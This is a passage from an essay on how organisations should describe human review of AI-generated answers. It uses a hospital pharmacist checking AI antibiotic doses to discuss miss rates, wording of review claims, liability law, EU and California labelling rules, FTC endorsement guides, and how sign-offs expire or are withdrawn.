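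Even an unused veto matters, because readers might never have known about the review if Anthropic had used it. A vendor that displays only its approved answers creates the same problem. METR has also published unfavourable reviews of Anthropic's work, which is some reassurance. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

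That is a different finding from "the risk is high", and a reviewer of AI answers needs a way to record a similar one. The pharmacist may think that 350 mg is probably right but that the guideline the answer cites doesn't show it. If her screen offers only "approve" and "reject", she can't record that opinion accurately.

In November 2026 METR reviewed the August report's section on the same subject, this time with extensive access to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but adds that they had plausibly already crossed their early warning threshold. Both points are in one sentence, which makes it harder to quote the agreement without the reservation.

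### A template

Nine items cover most of what a reader needs to know. In the rewrites below, we assume that the pharmacist caught 80 of 100 planted errors in the hospital's latest test.

| Item | Entry for the antibiotic answer |
|---|---|
| Proposition | 350 mg every 48 hours is the right dose and interval for this patient under the hospital's guideline |
| Output and model version | The exact text of the answer, from the November 2026 version of the AI system |
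| Reviewer's competence | Licensed hospital pharmacist, tested on antibiotic answers for patients with failing kidneys |
| Material seen | The doctor's question, the patient's chart at 14:03, and the guideline's page on kidney failure |
| Method | Recalculated the dose, compared the interval with the guideline, looked for allergies |
| Independence | Read the AI answer first; works for the hospital; earns nothing extra for approvals |
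| Known miss rate | 20 of 100 planted errors (95% interval 13% to 29%) |
| Exclusions | Drug interactions; whether last month's weight is still right |
| Date | 1 December 2026, 14:07 |

The proposition should come first because the other entries have to support it. If the method is "read the answer in 72 seconds", no amount of competence will justify the proposition in the table, and the pharmacist should choose a weaker one.

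The model version is quite important but easy to leave out. If the vendor updated the system on 2 December, the pharmacist's approval of this text is still valid, but the hospital's error rates for such answers may no longer be accurate.

Many readers will mistake the miss rate for the share of approved answers that are wrong. At a base rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%, that share is about 2.3%, or between 1.5% and 3.3% allowing for the size of the test. A short statement should give this share instead of the miss rate, and a full one should give both. If the hospital has measured neither figure, it should write "not measured". That will look bad, but leaving the line out lets readers assume the number is small.

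### Rewriting three common claims

"Doctor-approved" would be false here, because a doctor asked the question and a pharmacist approved the answer. Even with the right profession, it wouldn't tell a reader whether someone had approved this answer, the product, or the general idea of using AI for doses. A short version for the doctor who asked could be:

> A pharmacist checked this dose and interval against the patient's chart on 1 December 2026. She did not check drug interactions.

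The full version would be one click away:

> At 14:07 on 1 December 2026, a licensed hospital pharmacist approved 350 mg every 48 hours for this patient. She read the AI system's answer first. She then recalculated the dose, compared the interval with our guideline, and looked for allergies in the chart as it stood at 14:03. She did not check drug interactions or confirm the patient's weight, which was recorded a month ago. In our latest test she missed 20 of 100 planted errors. We estimate that about 2 in 100 of the answers she approves contain an error that could change treatment.

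"Verified by experts" usually appears on a website and refers to all the answers at once. "Verified" suggests that somebody established the truth of each answer, and "experts" that more than one person looked at it. The hospital could instead write:

> One pharmacist reviews each answer about doses. We estimate that about 2 in 100 approved answers still contain an error that could change treatment.

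In full:

> One licensed pharmacist reviews each answer about doses before the doctor sees it, and nobody routinely checks it again. Before review, about 10 in 100 answers contain an error that could change treatment, compared with about 2 in 100 approved answers after review. We based these estimates on an audit of unreviewed answers and a test with 100 planted errors, both in November 2026, using the version of the AI system we had then. We have not tested answers about children or chemotherapy.

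"Human in the loop" is a claim about the process, and it tells the reader only that there is a person somewhere. She might approve every answer, or she might watch a dashboard and have no way to stop one. The short version should say what she can do:

> The doctor cannot see an answer about doses until a pharmacist approves or corrects it.

The full version adds how much she has to do and what she does with her power:

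> The AI system sends every answer about doses to a pharmacist, who can open the patient's chart and correct or reject the answer. The doctor sees the answer only after the pharmacist has decided. A pharmacist reviews up to 400 answers in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each. In November 2026, our pharmacists corrected or rejected about 1 answer in 8.

A manager who doesn't want to publish the 72-second figure should probably change the workload, since the figure would be just as true if he left it out. If pharmacists read only one answer in twenty, after the doctor has already received it, the hospital should say that and not mention a human in the loop.

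A short version of the statement may leave out most of the full one, but it has to keep whatever would most change what the reader does. The doctor needs to know that the review didn't cover drug interactions, because he can check those himself. Someone deciding whether to trust the service needs to know what share of approved answers are wrong.

### Whether anyone reads the qualifications

The evidence suggests that readers ignore some qualifications but not others. It therefore only partly supports the objection that careful wording is wasted because people will see the word "pharmacist" and skip the rest.

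Garrett and Mitchell (2013), in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, gave mock jurors different versions of an examiner's testimony. The jurors gave a match about the same weight whether the examiner simply declared it or added stronger claims of certainty. They gave it less weight when he admitted that he could have made a mistake. If patients respond similarly, the hospital will gain little by choosing carefully between "reviewed" and "verified", and more by admitting that some approved answers are wrong.

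Numbers also convey probability more clearly than adjectives. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to interpret sentences from United Nations climate reports, in which "very likely" officially means a probability above 90%. Many readers took it to mean a much lower probability, even when they had the definitions. Their interpretations were closer to the official meaning when the sentence also included the numbers. A patient would probably interpret "a low risk of error" no more accurately.

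Van der Bles and colleagues found, in a series of experiments published in 2020, that giving a numerical range around a figure lowered people's trust in it only slightly, while vaguer verbal warnings lowered it more. This is some evidence against the worry managers may have that the numbers will frighten people away. But none of the experiments was about AI answers, and a patient may react more strongly to an error rate for answers about his own medicine than to a range around an unemployment figure.

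The objection is stronger for people who see the statement every day. The jurors and climate readers read the wording once, in an experiment, while a doctor might see the same line under forty answers a day. If the line never changes, it doesn't help him decide which answers to look at again, and he can reasonably stop reading it. The traffic-light ratings in Qazi and colleagues' second trial are some evidence that doctors use warnings that vary from case to case. But the doctors saw the ratings together with benchmark scores, so the trial can't show how much the ratings contributed.

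The hospital should therefore put the facts specific to this answer, such as the old weight or the unchecked interactions, next to the dose, and keep the error rates and procedures on a linked page. If most doctors will read only a few words, those words have to be true on their own. The wording could be "Dose checked, interactions not", which is about as short as "verified by experts".

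## Who may rely on the statement, for what and for how long

The pharmacist's signature gives the doctor evidence that 350 mg every 48 hours is the right dose, and it determines who is accountable if that dose is wrong. The evidence can change without the accountability changing, and vice versa, though people often treat them as one thing.

If the hospital signed a new contract under which the AI vendor paid every claim over an approved answer, the pharmacist would still check the charts exactly as she did before. If she missed 20% of errors, as in the hospital's latest test, about 2.3% of the answers she approved would still be wrong. An injured patient might find it easier to get compensation, but the review would prevent no more injuries than before.

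Suppose the hospital keeps the old contract but gives her less time for each answer, and her miss rate rises to 56%. Her name is still on every approval and she is formally as responsible as before, but about 6% of the approved answers are now wrong.

A company that promises "a licensed pharmacist takes full responsibility for every answer" tells readers whom to complain to if an answer is wrong. The promise is evidence of a dose's accuracy only if being responsible makes the pharmacist more careful, which is harder to establish than it sounds.

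### Blame without control

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people with little control over an automated system often get the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, a moral crumple zone is a person who protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought too much water was flowing, so they shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and the indirect reading was wrong. Managers had also left a recurring fault in the pipes unfixed for weeks. Newspapers mostly blamed human error.

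Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the safety driver. The lawyer Htin recounts in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that prosecutors later charged the driver with negligent homicide. She eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

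Elish also mentions a feature Tesla proposed in 2015 that would have made the driver "sign off" on each lane change by clicking the turn signal. The pharmacist's "approve" button is quite similar.

A handful of accidents can't show how common this is, and Elish studied press coverage and public perceptions rather than court judgments. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had spent months on it before the story became public. A pharmacist whose name is on a wrong dose is probably in a worse position than those technicians, because anyone can see that she had a chance to stop it.

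The usual reply is that accountability gives reviewers a reason to take care. According to Htin, Uber's safety driver was streaming a television show. A driver who expects to be held responsible for a death has a strong reason to watch the road. Blaming her doesn't require excusing Uber, since both can be at fault for the same accident.

This reply is right only when the reviewer is able to be more careful. A pharmacist with 72 seconds can't open more records, even if she fears a lawsuit. She can protect herself by rejecting more answers, but that delays treatment for patients whose answers were sound. Htin argues that a regulator who mandates a task people can't reliably perform is in effect mandating a breach of duty.

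Htin analyses the problem with a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that giving the pharmacist four minutes for each answer, instead of 72 seconds, would raise her catch rate from 44% to 80%. Over 1,000 answers with 100 errors, she would spend about 47 more hours and catch 36 more errors. At $80 an hour, the hospital would pay about $104 for each additional error caught. If one missed error in twenty adds a night in an American hospital, which costs roughly $3,000, the average loss per missed error is at least about $150, so by this formula the hospital is negligent if it doesn't provide the time.

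The pharmacist can't take that precaution because she doesn't set her workload. The incentive argument therefore strongly supports holding both her and her managers responsible, her for reading what is in front of her and them for the 72 seconds.

Clicking a button may also be a weak reminder of responsibility. Eileen Chou, a public policy researcher quoted by the University of Virginia, found in seven studies that common e-signatures lack the "symbolic weight" of signing by hand. Her studies were about honesty, so they don't directly show that a pharmacist who clicks will check less carefully than one who signs on paper.

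### How much control a signer must have

Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, a legal scholar, argues that a signer's legal fault should depend on whether she could control the process and whether she actually did. Her article deals with Spanish and French law, and Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) reproduces the abstract. She proposes four conditions for effective control:

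- access to the relevant information, such as the patient's chart
- a functional understanding of the system, which for the pharmacist might mean knowing that it often overlooks allergies
- a real possibility of contradicting the output
- effective power to intervene, for instance by keeping the dose from reaching the ward

These four forms of control overlap with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, but Silva Urdaneta asks who should pay. If the pharmacist has all four and approves the answer unread, she is a good candidate for fault. If the hospital never gave her the chart, she signed the approval but someone else had the control. Silva Urdaneta treats a log of the review as evidence about control, not as a form of it.

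Poor oversight alone would not make anyone liable, because the injured person still has to show that it caused the harm. If the pharmacist didn't open the chart, but the chart contained the same wrong weight as the AI answer, opening it would not have prevented the harm. Silva Urdaneta suggests that courts could sometimes use the doctrine of loss of chance, which compensates a person for losing a chance of a better outcome. If reviewers who open the chart catch 80% of wrong weights in AI answers, and the pharmacist missed one because she didn't open it, the patient lost an 80% chance of getting the right dose. A French court could then award 80% of the damages.

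That would make the hospital's planted-error tests useful to a patient's lawyer, so some managers might prefer not to run them. Courts could remove most of the temptation to skip the tests by treating the failure to test as itself careless.

Silva Urdaneta also rejects the idea that responsibility passes automatically to the hospital or the vendor when the signer lacked control. A court would have to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered. It might be the vendor if its software hid the patient's allergies, or the hospital if it set the pace at 400 answers a shift.

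### Who could rely on a professional's statement

A careless statement can reach far more people than a careless driver can hit. For about a century, courts have therefore limited who may sue over a professional's mistake and for which uses of the statement, mostly in cases about accountants and banks.

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), an accounting firm had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. Ultramares lent the importer money in reliance on the certificate, but the importer was insolvent. New York's highest court held that the accountants were not liable to Ultramares for mere negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

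The importer, as the client, could rely on the audit. An outsider could do so only if the purpose of the work was to serve him. In an earlier case, *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a seller hired public weighers to certify the weight of beans for a particular buyer, and the buyer could recover when the weight was wrong. The doctor who asked about the antibiotic is much more like the bean buyer than like Ultramares, because the pharmacist checks the answer for the doctor.

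Cardozo did let the lender pursue a claim for fraud. The accountants had stated as a fact, true to their own knowledge, that the balance sheet agreed with the company's books, and a jury might find that they had no such knowledge. A pharmacist who writes "compared with the chart" without opening the chart also claims knowledge she doesn't have, and the limits on negligence claims would not protect her from a claim for fraud.

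English courts took a different approach in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, so its bank asked the client's bank, Heller. Heller gave a favourable reference "without responsibility", the client failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that a person with special skill who knows someone is relying on his answer can owe them a duty of care, even without a contract. The agency could in principle have relied on the reference when deciding whether to give its client credit, but its claim failed because Heller had disclaimed responsibility.

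A disclaimer such as "for information only" under an approved dose would not protect a hospital from an injured patient's claim, because British law no longer lets businesses exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. Even for financial losses, a disclaimer has to be reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the House of Lords held that a surveyor could not rely on one when he had valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and knew that the buyer would probably rely on his valuation.

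A person may be entitled to rely on a statement for one purpose but not for another, as *Caparo v Dickman* (1990) illustrates. Caparo owned shares in an electronics company, bought more after the audited accounts appeared, and took the company over. It claimed that the accounts showed a profit when the company had made a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed their duty to the shareholders as a body, to help them supervise the directors, and that Caparo could not rely on the audit to decide whether to buy shares. Similarly, the doctor may rely on the pharmacist's approval to prescribe today's dose, but if he later joins the committee that buys software, he can't treat that approval as an assurance that the AI system is worth buying.

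Many American courts now follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that isn't binding unless a court adopts it. Under that section, a professional who carelessly gives false business information is liable to a limited group of people whom she intends to guide, or whom she knows her client intends to guide. She needn't know their names, which makes the rule somewhat more generous to them than *Ultramares*. She is liable only for losses in the transaction she had in mind or a substantially similar one. An insurer that received the hospital's review statement to set the hospital's premium might qualify, but one that found the statement online probably wouldn't.

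These rules all concern financial loss. When careless information leads to physical injury, courts generally apply wider rules, and section 311 of the same Restatement covers third parties whom the speaker should expect the information to endanger. A patient can therefore have a claim over a wrong dose even though the pharmacist addressed her approval to his doctor. Naming the permitted users may protect the hospital from an investor's claim, but it will do little to protect it from the patient's.

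The cases also don't determine who has good reason to believe a statement. Ultramares had much the same evidence about the importer's finances as a lender named by the auditors would have had, just as a nurse who overhears the pharmacist has the same evidence as the doctor. The court decided only that Ultramares could not recover damages from the auditors for negligence.

### Rules that let a reviewed text go unlabelled

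Some laws, such as Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, require organisations to say when AI has written a text unless a person has reviewed it. Article 14 has been postponed, but according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the duties in Article 50(4) began on 2 August 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

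The article covers AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, which include public health. An organisation doesn't have to label such text if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's guidance (2026), human review requires people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. A spell-check, an automated review or a cursory approval doesn't count. The publisher must also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

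All this would apply to a hospital's public web page about antibiotics, but it does not apply to the pharmacist's answers, because a reply to one doctor is not a publication.

California's law has looser requirements for the review. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies when hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" it. The law doesn't define "reviewed" or require the provider to know the subject. Its definition of a provider covers everyone licensed under the state's healing arts laws, which include vets, so on a literal reading a vet's review would exempt a message about a patient's asthma.

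Neither law requires a particular level of accuracy. The European guidance requires someone to check the facts but sets no maximum error rate, and a publisher could check honestly and still miss a mistake. LexBlog notes that AB 3030 does not directly regulate what clinical messages contain. Other rules may fill part of this gap. The Medical Board of California (2026) refers separately to the standard of care in the circumstances, so a doctor who sends dangerous advice can't defend herself just by saying she read it first.

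The 20 doctors in Biro's simulation read AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them, which is almost exactly the review AB 3030 describes. At least 13 of them missed each error. Under this law, the replies with missed errors could have gone to patients without the warning that AI was involved.

Readers can't infer much from a missing label under either law. A person may have written the text, an AI system may have written it and someone reviewed it, or the publisher may be breaking the law. Neither law prevents a hospital from saying both that AI drafted a message and that a pharmacist checked it, and saying both would usually be more useful to the patient.

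### Experts in advertisements

An American website that advertises its answers as "doctor reviewed" also has to consider the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. Naming an outside doctor on the home page would probably qualify, but a pharmacist's note to a colleague would not, because it isn't advertising. The guides are the agency's interpretation of the law and not binding rules, but it can act against companies that ignore them.

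Section 255.3, the Federal Trade Commission's *Expert endorsements* (2014), requires a person presented as an expert to have the relevant expertise and to have used it to evaluate the product. A heart surgeon lacks the relevant expertise to endorse answers about skin creams, and a dermatologist who endorses them without reading any hasn't used hers. The evaluation must also be at least as extensive as an expert of that kind would normally need to support her conclusions, so a broader claim requires more work. Reading ten answers may support the claim that those ten were sound, but not that the service gives reliable advice.

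If an advertiser presents an organisation as the expert, as in "approved by our medical association", the Federal Trade Commission (2025) expects the organisation to use experts suited to judging that product.

This comes closer to a standard of accuracy than either labelling law, because even a sincere endorsement may not convey anything that would be deceptive if the advertiser said it directly. In one of the FTC's examples, a dermatologist calls an acne treatment "clinically proven" after reading a study with obvious, serious flaws. She can be liable because an expert should have noticed them. If the company had shown her a sound study and hidden a better one that found no benefit, only the company would be liable. A vendor that shows its reviewer fifty good answers and hides the bad ones should expect similar treatment.

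The guides also cover endorsements that go out of date. If a builder praises a brand of paint and the manufacturer then changes the formula, the manufacturer has to ask whether he still holds the same view before using his endorsement again. The builder may leave his old post online if its date is clear, but the manufacturer can't share it as if it described the new paint. Similarly, an AI vendor that updates its model should ask the doctors whose praise it still displays whether they hold the same view of the new version.

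### Setting limits on a sign-off

The hospital can build these limits into the approval itself. Besides the dose and the exclusions, it should state who may use the approval, for what, and when it ends:

> Dr Lee and the nurses treating this patient may rely on this statement for the doses due on 1 and 3 December 2026. It ends earlier if a new weight or kidney result enters the chart.

The restriction to one patient is the most important part. Another doctor might find the answer in the system and copy it for a different 70-kilogram patient with failing kidneys. That doctor would have some evidence that the dosing rule is right, but the pharmacist never looked at the second patient's chart, and that patient may be allergic to the drug.

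A public website can't name its readers, but it can specify who an answer is for, such as adults with healthy kidneys, and tell everyone else to ask a pharmacist.

Different changes affect different parts of the claim:

| What changes | What ends | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| The case, such as a new kidney result | The approval of any further doses | Send the answer back to a pharmacist before the next dose |
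| A source, such as a new edition of the guideline | Every current approval that used the replaced page | Find those approvals and review them, most dangerous drugs first |
| The wording, because an AI tool has rewritten the approved answer | The approval, as far as the new text is concerned | Get a new sign-off before anyone uses the text |
| The model behind the answers | The published error rates, but not this approval | Mark the rates as out of date and repeat the tests |

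The third row is easy to overlook. A tool that condenses answers for the nurses' handover could change "350 mg every 48 hours" to "350 mg for 48 hours" and keep the pharmacist's name underneath. The European Commission's guidance treats published text the same way, in that any substantive AI change after sign-off voids the exception from labelling. Software can enforce this by removing the approval whenever the text no longer matches the version the pharmacist signed.

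If every approval expired and had to be renewed once, the pharmacist would have 800 answers to review each shift instead of 400, and 36 seconds for each instead of 72. It therefore makes more sense for most approvals to end when something relevant changes than after a fixed number of days. The answer about keeping ear drops in the fridge can remain approved until the manufacturer changes its storage instructions.

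### Withdrawing a sign-off

Sometimes the approval was wrong from the start. On 2 December a nurse weighs the patient at 58 kilograms, which was probably also his weight when the pharmacist signed. At 5 mg per kilogram, his dose should have been 290 mg.

American auditors have a procedure for this. An auditor who learns that facts existing when she signed would have changed her report must ask the client to tell the people known to be relying on it. If the client refuses, she generally has to notify regulators and, where practicable, those people herself. The hospital could do something similar:

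1. The pharmacist marks the approval as withdrawn and gives the reason. The software removes it from the answer but keeps the original record.
2. The software alerts the doctor, the nurse responsible for the next dose, and anyone else who has opened the answer since she approved it. If a dose is due soon, somebody phones the ward.
3. Each of them confirms that they have seen the alert, and a colleague chases those who haven't.
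4. The hospital looks for other approvals that depend on the same mistake, such as other doses for this patient that used the old weight.

The doctor then has to consider the doses the patient has already received, which no withdrawal can undo.

Pharmacists also have to be willing to withdraw their approvals. If each withdrawal means a long form and a mark on her record, a pharmacist will be tempted to let a doubtful approval stand and hope the dose does no harm. Managers should count withdrawals when they estimate how many errors their reviewers miss, but punishing reviewers for withdrawals would mostly reduce the number reported.

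The software can't update an answer that somebody has printed or pasted into an email, so each copy should show when the approval ends and include a link or code that a nurse can use to check whether the approval is still valid.
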